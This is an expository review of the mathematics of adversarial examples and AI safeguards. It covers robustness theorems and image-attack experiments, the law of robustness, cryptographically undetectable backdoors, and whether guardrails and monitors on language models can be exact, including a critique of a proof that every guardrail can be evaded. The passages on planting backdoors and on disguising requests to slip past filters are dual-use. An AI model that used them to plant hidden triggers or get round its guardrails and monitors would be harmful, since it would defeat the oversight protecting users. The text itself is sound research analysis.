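One of their examples uses the same kind of sphere on which Shafahi and colleagues had proved that adversarial examples are inevitable. The first class is packed within 0.1 of the north pole, and the second is spread evenly over the rest. The first class has an infinite peak density, so the earlier theorem gives no information about it. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class is near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A dividing line 0.8 from the pole is therefore at least 0.7 from every point in the first class and almost as far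 from nearly every point in the second.

Pal and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because those theorems assume that classes are spread out. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one may be much harder.

Measurements on real images suggest that geometry leaves a lot of room to move errors farther away. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of the probability but lay an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The region was hypothetical, and no trained network makes errors in that pattern, but it shows that a 1% error rate doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

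Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a more systematic test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Their program searches for an error region that has a given probability but is as far as possible from the other images. In most settings they tried, the best robust networks did much worse than concentration alone would require. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise says the sphere theorem is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

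### Attacks at higher resolution

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of how the number of dimensions affects real classifiers. They used three collections of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier has to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

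The researchers first checked whether these classes were spread out enough for the inevitability theorems to apply. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they varied most, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). In the worked example above, λ was 0.01. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80 for VegSeed, 0.82 for Food-30 and 1.28 for ResynthDB. At 96 by 96 pixels, it averaged 2.91, 2.27 and 2.70, respectively.

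These values make Shafahi and colleagues' theorem useless for real images. With λ = 0.80 and 3,072 numbers per image, the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 28, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

The estimates are rough. The collections had too few images for the calculation, so the researchers made at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. A box around these variants may be smaller than the region containing every possible picture of, say, a pizza. But the values of λ would have to be hundreds of times too high for the theorem to be informative at the size of real attacks.

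By this measure, real images satisfy Pal and colleagues' first condition, so robust classifiers might exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not test the second because measuring the separation between whole classes of natural images is generally intractable.

They then attacked 192 trained networks, one for each combination of four network designs, four resolutions, the three collections, and four kinds of training or defence (ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal). They used a version of projected gradient descent tuned to find the smallest change that would fool each network.

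The table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. The change per number is the square root of the average squared change, and the total is the ℓ2 norm of the whole change.

| Collection | Change per number, 64 × 64 | Change per number, 400 × 400 | Total change, 64 × 64 | Total change, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
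| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.93 | 1.25 |

The average squared change fell by a factor of about 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. The trend extended beyond the most robust networks, since on Food-30 and ResynthDB all 32 combinations of network and defence needed a smaller change per number at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

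Whether this makes attacks "easier" depends on the measure. The total change in the table generally rose, because a larger image has more numbers to alter, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Enlarging a 64 by 64 picture to 400 by 400 would make the total size of the same visible alteration 6.25 times as large. For a few networks the total fell. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used design, needed a total change of 0.29 on small ResynthDB images and 0.16 on large ones. Some of these alterations are so slight that an ordinary image file might not preserve them.

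An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has to make a somewhat larger change than one who will accept any wrong answer. At the highest resolution, the average squared change was 2.25 times as large for VegSeed, 2.63 times for Food-30 and 3.90 times for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that this difference should disappear as the number of dimensions grows, though their proof also assumes spread-out classes. The measured ratio was lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest for the two collections of photographs, but slightly higher for ResynthDB.

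### Why resolution matters

The theorems that predicted more fragile classifiers in high dimensions don't apply to these images, but the classifiers still became more fragile. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

An earlier result by Shafahi and colleagues helps narrow this down. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that if the enlarged image is b times as wide, the change needed to fool the best possible classifier is b times as large in the ℓ2 norm. The change per pixel stays the same, so the higher resolution has no real effect on how robust a classifier can be. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicted.

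Part of the proof also applies to photographs. A classifier for 256 by 256 images can average each block of four by four pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64 by 64 images. Averaging never increases the average squared change, so fooling the combined classifier takes at least as large an average squared change as fooling the smaller one. On VegSeed, the most robust network at 64 by 64 withstood about nine times the average squared change that fooled the best one at 256 by 256. Apart from small differences between methods of shrinking a picture, nothing about the larger images prevents a classifier from being as robust as the 64 by 64 network.

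Such a classifier would be less accurate because it ignores fine detail, and networks trained on smaller images did typically have lower accuracy. So the extra fragility at high resolution probably comes from how trained networks use detail. This would also explain why the effect was strongest for ResynthDB, since the differences between image generators are much subtler than those between pizza and macarons.

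How easily a network can be fooled also depends on the kind of image. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs, which contain 3,072 numbers each, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 numbers. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube.

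### Convolutional networks before training

The theorems so far concern the data, but *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, from February 2026, proves one about the networks themselves. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture.

"Most" refers to untrained networks with random weights. The theorem covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers and limits on how wide each layer can be relative to the one before. The functions between layers must be smooth, which excludes the very common ReLU because it has a sharp corner at zero. For any given input whose numbers lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of roughly constant length from that input changes the answer of at least 95% of these networks.

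If most of the input's numbers are not close to zero, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, where d is how many numbers the input contains. For an image with 3,072 numbers, 1/√d is about 2%. No attack can work in general with a much smaller step, because even a simple linear classifier with random weights requires a change of about this size.

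The proof compares the network's output with its gradient. The sign of the output decides the class, and the output is usually within some constant a of zero. The gradient's length is usually at least some constant C. Close to the original input, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

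For these networks, both the existence claim and the search claim hold without any assumption about how images are distributed. But a network with random weights can't recognise anything, so it isn't a useful model. The theorem doesn't show whether training would remove the weakness. It does show that a network can be fragile before it has learned any features from data, which is hard to explain if fragile features are the only cause of adversarial examples.

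## Robust models that exist but are hard to find or check

Pal and colleagues' theorem leaves room for robust image classifiers, but nobody has trained one that withstands attack on nearly every photograph. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for such failures:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
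- The data is sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

For a given task, the existence claim is true only under the first explanation. Under the other three, a useful model without adversarial examples exists, but developers may be unable to produce it. Another obstacle is that a robust model may have to be much larger than one that is merely accurate.

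### The law of robustness

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, measures how steep it can get. Moving the input a distance r in the ℓ2 norm changes the output by at most L × r. Suppose a model gives a cat picture a score of 1, and negative scores mean "dog". If L is 2, an attacker has to change the picture by a distance of at least 0.5 to change the label, but if L is 50, a distance of 0.02 might be enough.

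Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on L for models that fit their training data very closely. If the model has p parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and there are n training examples of d numbers each, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples, just as n unknowns are normally enough to satisfy n equations. But with p = n, the formula gives L ≥ √d, which is about 55 for a small colour photograph stored as 3,072 numbers. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, which is 3,072 times as many for photographs of this size.

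The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. Where measure concentrates, a function that isn't steep has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be close to 1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

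Bubeck and Sellke also described a model that nearly reaches this limit. It stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around each one, with a height that matches the example's label. That takes n(d + 1) parameters, d for each example's position and one for its label.

The law applies only when the labels are noisy, meaning the input doesn't fully determine the label, and the model fits some of this noise. The sign rule has no noise to fit, and it classifies any number of examples correctly with a single parameter. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which this helped.

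Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the true number is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. A similar estimate for ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, gives 10 billion to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative". The law is about training error and the ℓ2 norm, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new digits under ℓ∞ attacks.

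### Extensions and limits of the law

The law also assumes that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions, and nobody has shown that photographs do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and obtains a weaker limit, √(n/p). This limit lacks the factor d, so it no longer implies that a model with as many parameters as examples must be steep. How much the law explains about real classifiers therefore depends heavily on the geometry of real images.

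Several papers extended the law in 2026. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the law's original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activation functions. Bubeck and Sellke had needed to limit the size of the weights, and had shown that three-layer networks with enormous weights can break the law. Shmalo proved that enormous weights don't allow these two-layer networks to break it.

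A classifier's Lipschitz constant isn't informative because its output jumps from one label to another. The Lipschitz constant of a network's scores isn't informative either, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the score function ten times as steep without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label. They proved that if a classifier with about as many parameters as examples fits noisy data closely, this distance is at most roughly 1/√d of a typical input's length, up to constant factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, but the increase eventually levelled off. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of new photographs correctly,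 so the experiments are weak evidence about the best image classifiers.

Having enough parameters doesn't make a model robust. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) cites earlier work in which random-feature models remained fragile, by the measure used there, however large they became. Peter's own theorems extend the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

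Even a smooth model may be robust only near its training examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. Suppose noise keeps the average squared error on new examples at 0.25 or more, but a model fits its training examples so closely that its error on them is 0.04. If L times the attacker's budget is 0.1, the error on attacked training examples is at most (√0.04 + 0.1)², or 0.09, while the error on attacked new examples is still at least 0.25. A developer who tested the model only on its training examples would greatly overestimate its robustness.

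### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a task in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. As Bubeck and colleagues summarise it, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one requires on the order of √d examples.

A similar case shows why robust models are harder to find. Suppose an image has 10,000 numbers. In class A, each number averages either 1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and class B has the opposite pattern. Every number also contains random noise with a typical size of 5, which hides the pattern in any single image. A developer can still build an accurate linear classifier by using one class A image as its weights. New class A images then score 10,000 on average, with a typical variation of about 2,600, so almost none fall below zero.

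But these weights are mostly noise. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.5 in the most damaging direction lowers the score by about 20,000, which flips the answer. If the developer averages 25 class A images, the noise in the weights shrinks from 5 to 1, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800. That leaves it around 4,200, so the classifier is still right.

One image is enough for ordinary learning if the noise is no larger than roughly the fourth root of d. The number of images needed to average the noise away grows with the square of the noise level, so at that limit it takes roughly √d images.

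The increase in training examples is moderate, from one to about 100 when d is 10,000. Two papers from August and September 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri), showed that in the worst case robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

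The VC dimension of a set of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive if above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single number either way, but none of them can label 3 positive and 5 negative. If at least one rule in the set is robust, the number of examples needed to learn robustly grows in proportion to the VC dimension, as it does in ordinary learning. This holds whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make, as long as the developer knows which changes are allowed. Under the best previous guarantee, the number of examples grew exponentially with the VC dimension.

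These results don't contradict those of Schmidt and colleagues, who studied a distribution that is unusually easy to learn when nobody attacks. A guarantee that covers every distribution requires at least thousands of examples even without an attacker, because linear rules on inputs of 10,000 numbers have a VC dimension of 10,001.

### Why a majority vote helps

Both 2026 methods train many rules on different random selections of the examples and take a majority vote. Choosing a single rule isn't always enough. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1 that contains a robust rule, but from which no learning method can reliably pick one.

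Voting works because the rules have different weak spots. Each rule correctly classifies every allowed alteration of the examples it was trained on, so it can fail only near other inputs. An attacker may be able to fool almost any single rule near a new input, but may need a different alteration for each. If one alteration fools only 1 of 100 rules, the vote is still 99 to 1. The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues combined lacked this protection because a single alteration often fooled most of them.

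Finding a robust model can take far more computation than ordinary learning. Montasser proved that for some sets of rules with a VC dimension of v, any method built on robust training needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs, however much data it has. For v = 20, that is about two million runs, while ordinary learning needs only three. Many natural sets of rules require far fewer, and for linear rules the number is roughly proportional to v. The theorems also assume that each run finds a rule with the fewest possible errors on attacked training examples. Adversarial training only approximates this, so nobody can yet apply the guarantees directly to large neural networks.

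### When finding the robust model is intractable

Bubeck and colleagues proved that computation can be the only obstacle to finding a robust model. They built a two-class task for which a fast program can learn an accurate but fragile linear rule. A robust rule also exists, and a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify it.

A searcher with unlimited computing power could try every candidate rule and keep one that withstands attack on the examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^1000 candidates, thousands of examples could be enough, but trying every candidate would take 2^1000 steps.

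The theorem applies to statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, such as the average brightness of a pixel in cat pictures. Most known learning methods are of this kind, including the gradient-based training of neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues hid the robust difference between the classes in a few randomly chosen directions. The classes are far apart along these directions, but many of their averages match those of random noise. A statistical query algorithm that isn't given these directions needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, even if every answer is extremely precise.

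Bubeck and colleagues believed the task was also hard for methods that don't rely on averages, such as labelling an input by its nearest training example, but could not prove it. Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues built a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption (*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, 2018). The robust classifier in that task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks in which robust classification is possible but computationally inefficient.

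All of these tasks are artificial, and they don't show that robust rules for classifying photographs are hard to find in the same way. People classify photographs fairly robustly. Adversarial training is also a gradient method, and its progress on CIFAR-10 shows that it can learn at least part of what a robust classifier needs. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of the computation needed for further progress suggests that computation is a serious obstacle for current methods, but a better algorithm might need much less.

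### Stable networks that training misses

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that training can produce unstable networks for tasks that other networks solve stably. In their main theorem, training misses the stable networks because developers choose a network's size before training it.

In their tasks, the correct label depends only on the first number in the input. That number's range is divided into stripes that alternate between two classes and get narrower towards zero. The data also contains a misleading clue, a second number that is 0 for one class and a tiny value δ for the other. Even a small network can use this clue to classify every training and test example correctly. But an attacker can then change the network's answer by changing the second number by δ, which doesn't affect the correct label.

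A network that learned the stripes would not need the clue. But a ReLU network of a given size can switch its answer only a limited number of times along a line. Once the examples cover enough stripes, every network of that size makes mistakes on or very close to some of the examples, whatever the training method. A larger network can represent all the stripes the examples cover, and so be accurate and stable around those examples.

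Adding data without enlarging the network therefore makes the problem worse. Adversarial training can't solve it either, because the theorem covers every network of the chosen size.

Bastounis and colleagues present this as a barrier for standard deep learning in general, but the theorem applies to specially built tasks. Developers do choose larger networks for larger datasets. The theorem also guarantees that the larger network is stable only against small changes. The maximum size of these changes shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so doubling the data divides it by 16.

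Their second theorem is about computing a network rather than choosing its size. For some training sets, a best-fitting network exists, but no algorithm can reliably compute its outputs, even on the training examples. A randomized algorithm has at most a 50% chance of success in the worst case. These algorithms can read the training data to any finite number of digits but cannot access the exact values, and in these tasks an arbitrarily small difference can matter.

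Stable and unstable networks can also be hard to tell apart. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, describe a 2023 result in which both kinds classify perfectly and have weights arbitrarily close to each other.

### Backdoors that tests cannot detect

Checking a model is even harder if the person who trained it wants to hide something. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone with secret knowledge change the model's answers by altering its inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

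The first covers any machine learning model, but only in the black-box setting. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious developer can add a backdoor that nobody can detect by sending the model inputs and examining its outputs.

The second result holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. It covers certain algorithms that learn from random features, where the program picks the features at random and training only determines how to combine them. The developer can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random choices. The result also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't cover the usual way of training neural networks, in which every layer is trained.

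Where these results apply, whoever planted the backdoor can make the model fail at will, but nobody else with realistic computing power can detect it. No efficient test can therefore accept the honestly trained models and reject the backdoored ones, because such a test would detect the backdoor.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to recover correct answers without learning whether the model has a backdoor. Their guarantees require the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function.

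Suppose the correct answer for x + r is always the sum of the correct answers for x and r. A user who distrusts the model's answer for x can pick a random r, run the model on x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. An attacker may have prepared x, but could not have predicted x + r or r. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is very likely to be right. Labels for photographs don't add up in this way, so the method doesn't give image classifiers the same protection.

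### Hardness as a defence

Garg and colleagues showed that computational hardness can also protect a classifier. Their signature-checking construction works when there is a limit on how many of the input's numbers the attacker may change.

They also proved that this kind of defence requires computational hardness. Suppose a program can generate a task's data efficiently, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can find adversarial examples more often than any efficient attacker can. Then an efficient program can also generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of solving. If P = NP, no such puzzles exist, so this kind of defence is impossible.

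A proof that adversarial examples exist doesn't show that an attacker can find them, because the search can be computationally too hard. Such a proof can compare volumes or count possibilities without giving any method for finding an example. Proving that an attacker can find one also requires showing that some attack succeeds in a reasonable time.

A proof of the search claim therefore needs an extra assumption. For instance, the polynomial-time attack in *Computational Concentration of Measure* relies on the parts of an input being independent. Signed inputs don't meet this condition because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

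Ordinary image classifiers show no sign of similar protection, so a defender who wants to rely on computational hardness has to build it in. Attackers can also use hardness, for example by disguising a forbidden request so that a filter with limited computing power can't recognise it.

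## Theorems about guardrails on language models

The newest versions of the claim that no defence can work concern the guardrails on language models. Testers have bypassed most of the guardrails they examined. Their results can't prove that every future guardrail will fail, but several recent theorems seem to do so.

Any such theorem must require the guardrail to let acceptable requests through. Otherwise, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, just as a constant function would be a counterexample to the existence claim if it omitted the word "useful".

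### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. For example, whether a program ever deletes a file is a behavioural property, but whether it has more than 100 lines is not.

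The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, a program could run the tester on its own code and then do the opposite of what the tester predicted.

Suppose a company sells a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it ever deletes a file. To find out whether program A stops on a certain input, a customer writes program B, which simulates A on that input without letting it touch real files, and then deletes a file. B deletes a file if and only if A stops. The checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which works the same way for other properties.

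Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return. A program can do damage without ever returning a result, so *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for the actions that programs take while they run.

Both versions rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints the number 5 and stops can see that it never deletes a file. Procedures for restricted classes of programs are also possible. A developer who accepts only programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps can run each one on a given input and see what it does. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" for some programs can even take any program as input.

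A company that deploys a language model needs an answer about one system, which it designed itself. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out finding that answer.

### Building systems that pass the check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume that developers already have a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can still build a system that provably does, by starting with components they have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

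An ordinary neural network always finishes its computation, because it has a finite number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of computation. If its inputs also have a fixed size, a program could in principle run the network on every possible input and show each output to the judge. In practice, there are far too many possible inputs. A small colour photograph made up of 3,072 eight-bit numbers has 2^24,576 possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits.

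Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs much less computation: run the judge every time someone uses the model, and replace any output it rejects with a standard output that it accepts. The judge then accepts the combined system's output on every input, whatever the model does. For example, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture shows a cat might sometimes fall below 0 or above 1. A final step that changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability.

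This method works only if the model finishes, since the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A language model writes one token at a time and might never produce the one that ends its answer, so developers limit the answer's length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a separate limit, and Melo and colleagues propose building one into every such system. They also argue that guaranteed stopping makes other properties decidable, but this requires limiting the input too. For example, a program could take any whole number n, simulate another program for n steps, and output something forbidden if the other program has stopped by then. The first program always finishes, but deciding whether any n makes it output something forbidden would solve the halting problem.

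For any policy that a program can judge, the combined system is a counterexample to the claim that there is no defence, provided it still gives useful answers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is again defining what counts as acceptable.

### Policies that a guardrail can enforce exactly

In November 2026 Amer and colleagues worked out when a guardrail can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guardrail as a program that blocks or passes each output. They proved that if a model can produce every possible string of text, an exact guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly tell for every string whether the policy forbids it.

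In one direction of the proof, a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. In the other, an exact guard gives the right verdict on every string the model can produce. The model can produce every string, so the guard decides the policy.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them. No guard can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one, or a policy that forbids exactly the programs that would take some harmful action, because both policies are undecidable.

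For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy. A guard that completely avoids one kind of mistake, either letting forbidden outputs through or blocking permitted ones, must therefore make infinitely many of the other kind.

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes only the permitted strings in a large but finite set that covers nearly everything the model produces. However, no general method can build such guards for an undecidable policy.

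Low average error is also weak evidence of how often attackers succeed, because they choose their prompts. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers get a forbidden output 10% of the time, then at least one use in 10,000 ends with a forbidden output, even if ordinary users never see a mistake.

Some harmful actions are easier to block when a program attempts them than to predict beforehand. No guard can read an arbitrary program and determine whether it will ever delete a file, but an operating system can block the deletion. Amer and colleagues call this kind of safeguard a monitor. They proved that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can observe and stop every action. Monitors suit agents, which act by sending commands to other software. They don't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor then has to judge the text before anyone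 reads it.

### Vassilev's proof

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 appears to reach a much broader conclusion. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules that a program can apply to prove statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

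The proof starts with a policy and the set of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". It also uses a checker, a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

Vassilev first argues that the set of blocked prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member. Adding harmless text to that prompt would give a longer one that the policy should also block, which is a contradiction.

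Next, Vassilev picks a whole number n and considers this statement about a blocked prompt x:

"every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n"

The statement is about the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves is likely to print them.

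For any n, the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one string, so they can produce only finitely many blocked prompts, and the statement is true of all the others.

Vassilev then describes a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. If the checker ever accepts a proof that some blocked prompt x has complexity above n, the program outputs x and stops.

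This search program is short because most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. Suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000. Writing n takes 20 bits, so the whole program has 10,020 bits. If it output a prompt x, a program of 10,020 bits would have produced a string that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000 bits. That would mean the checker had accepted a false statement, which it never does.

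The search program therefore never outputs anything. With this n, the checker accepts no proof that any particular blocked prompt has complexity above 1,000,000 bits, although infinitely many of them do.

The argument so far applies Chaitin's theorem to a list of blocked prompts. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" and make the AI system output undesirable information.

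### From complexity to evasion

The proof doesn't support this last step. The checker fails to prove how complex a prompt is, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids the prompt. Vassilev's first example of a statement for the checker, that x is a prompt that is unacceptable under the policy, would be relevant, but the proof uses the statement about complexity instead. By definition, the policy also blocks every prompt that the proof discusses.

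Suppose a policy forbids any prompt that contains the word "tulip", and the guardrail searches each prompt for that word. There are infinitely many such prompts, and Chaitin's theorem implies that, for a large enough n, the guardrail can't prove that any particular one has Kolmogorov complexity above n. But it still blocks all of them, because it only has to find the word.

An attacker could ask about tulips without using the word, which is how keyword filters usually fail. But a policy that forbids the topic is different from one that forbids the word, and a proof about the topic policy would have to show that the guardrail misses some prompt about tulips. Vassilev's proof contains no premise about topics, meaning or harm.

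A guardrail that blocks every string is an even simpler test of the theorem. For large enough n, the checker again can't prove that any blocked string has complexity above n, yet no prompt evades the guardrail. A correct theorem would have to exclude this case by requiring the guardrail to let some prompts through, but Vassilev's theorem has no such requirement.

Vassilev presents the result as the strongest and most general of its kind because it assumes only that AI systems work by computation. The tulip filter also works by computation, so that assumption can't be enough to prove that every filter fails.

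Gödel's theorem applies only to sets of rules that can express enough arithmetic. Amer and colleagues point out that an algorithm can decide every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A guardrail is a system of rules, but that alone doesn't mean the theorem applies to it.

Real models limit the length of prompts, and Vassilev gives a second proof for this case. Part of it covers the possibility that every blocked prompt has a short program that outputs it. The statement about complexity is then false for all blocked prompts. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem is about true statements that the checker can't verify.

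With finitely many prompts, a perfect guardrail exists in principle for any precisely defined policy, because it could look up each prompt in a table of correct verdicts. Vassilev rightly notes that no organisation could check every prompt that fits into a modern model. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build the table, but it doesn't show that no defence can exist, which is what the theorem is supposed to show. A short rule can also cover a huge number of prompts without a table, as the tulip filter does.

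Amer and colleagues' theorem suggests a correct version. If a policy is undecidable and any string can be a prompt, a useful guardrail, meaning one that never blocks a permitted prompt, must let infinitely many forbidden prompts through. This version does not cover policies that a program can decide.

### How NIST reads the proof

NIST says that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust, and also makes the stronger claim that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, which someone only has to find. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeats the stronger claim for security professionals. The tulip filter and the guardrail that blocks everything are counterexamples to it, as long as breaking a guardrail means getting a prompt past it that its policy forbids.

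Amer and colleagues' survey of related work doesn't mention Vassilev, so their report is not a direct reply to him. But their theorem guarantees exact guards for some policies, which contradicts the broad reading of Vassilev's theorem. Amer and colleagues agree that nobody can promise a perfect guardrail for every policy, and warn against using that fact to justify a ban or excuse a poor safeguard.

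NIST's practical advice is more modest than its description of the proof. Vassilev recommends that organisations employ testers to look for new attacks, update their guardrails when the testers find one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

This is sensible advice, and the record of broken defences supports it without any theorem. It also implies that defenders can change whether the search claim holds. Vassilev stresses that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt, so its conclusion, even if correct, would not show how hard an attack is.

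### Filters that are much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a narrower theorem with explicit assumptions. It concerns a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The theorem assumes the following:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers can send the model prompts while they train the filter, but they have no access to the model's weights or design.
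- The filter must pass innocent prompts with high probability, and these prompts are varied.
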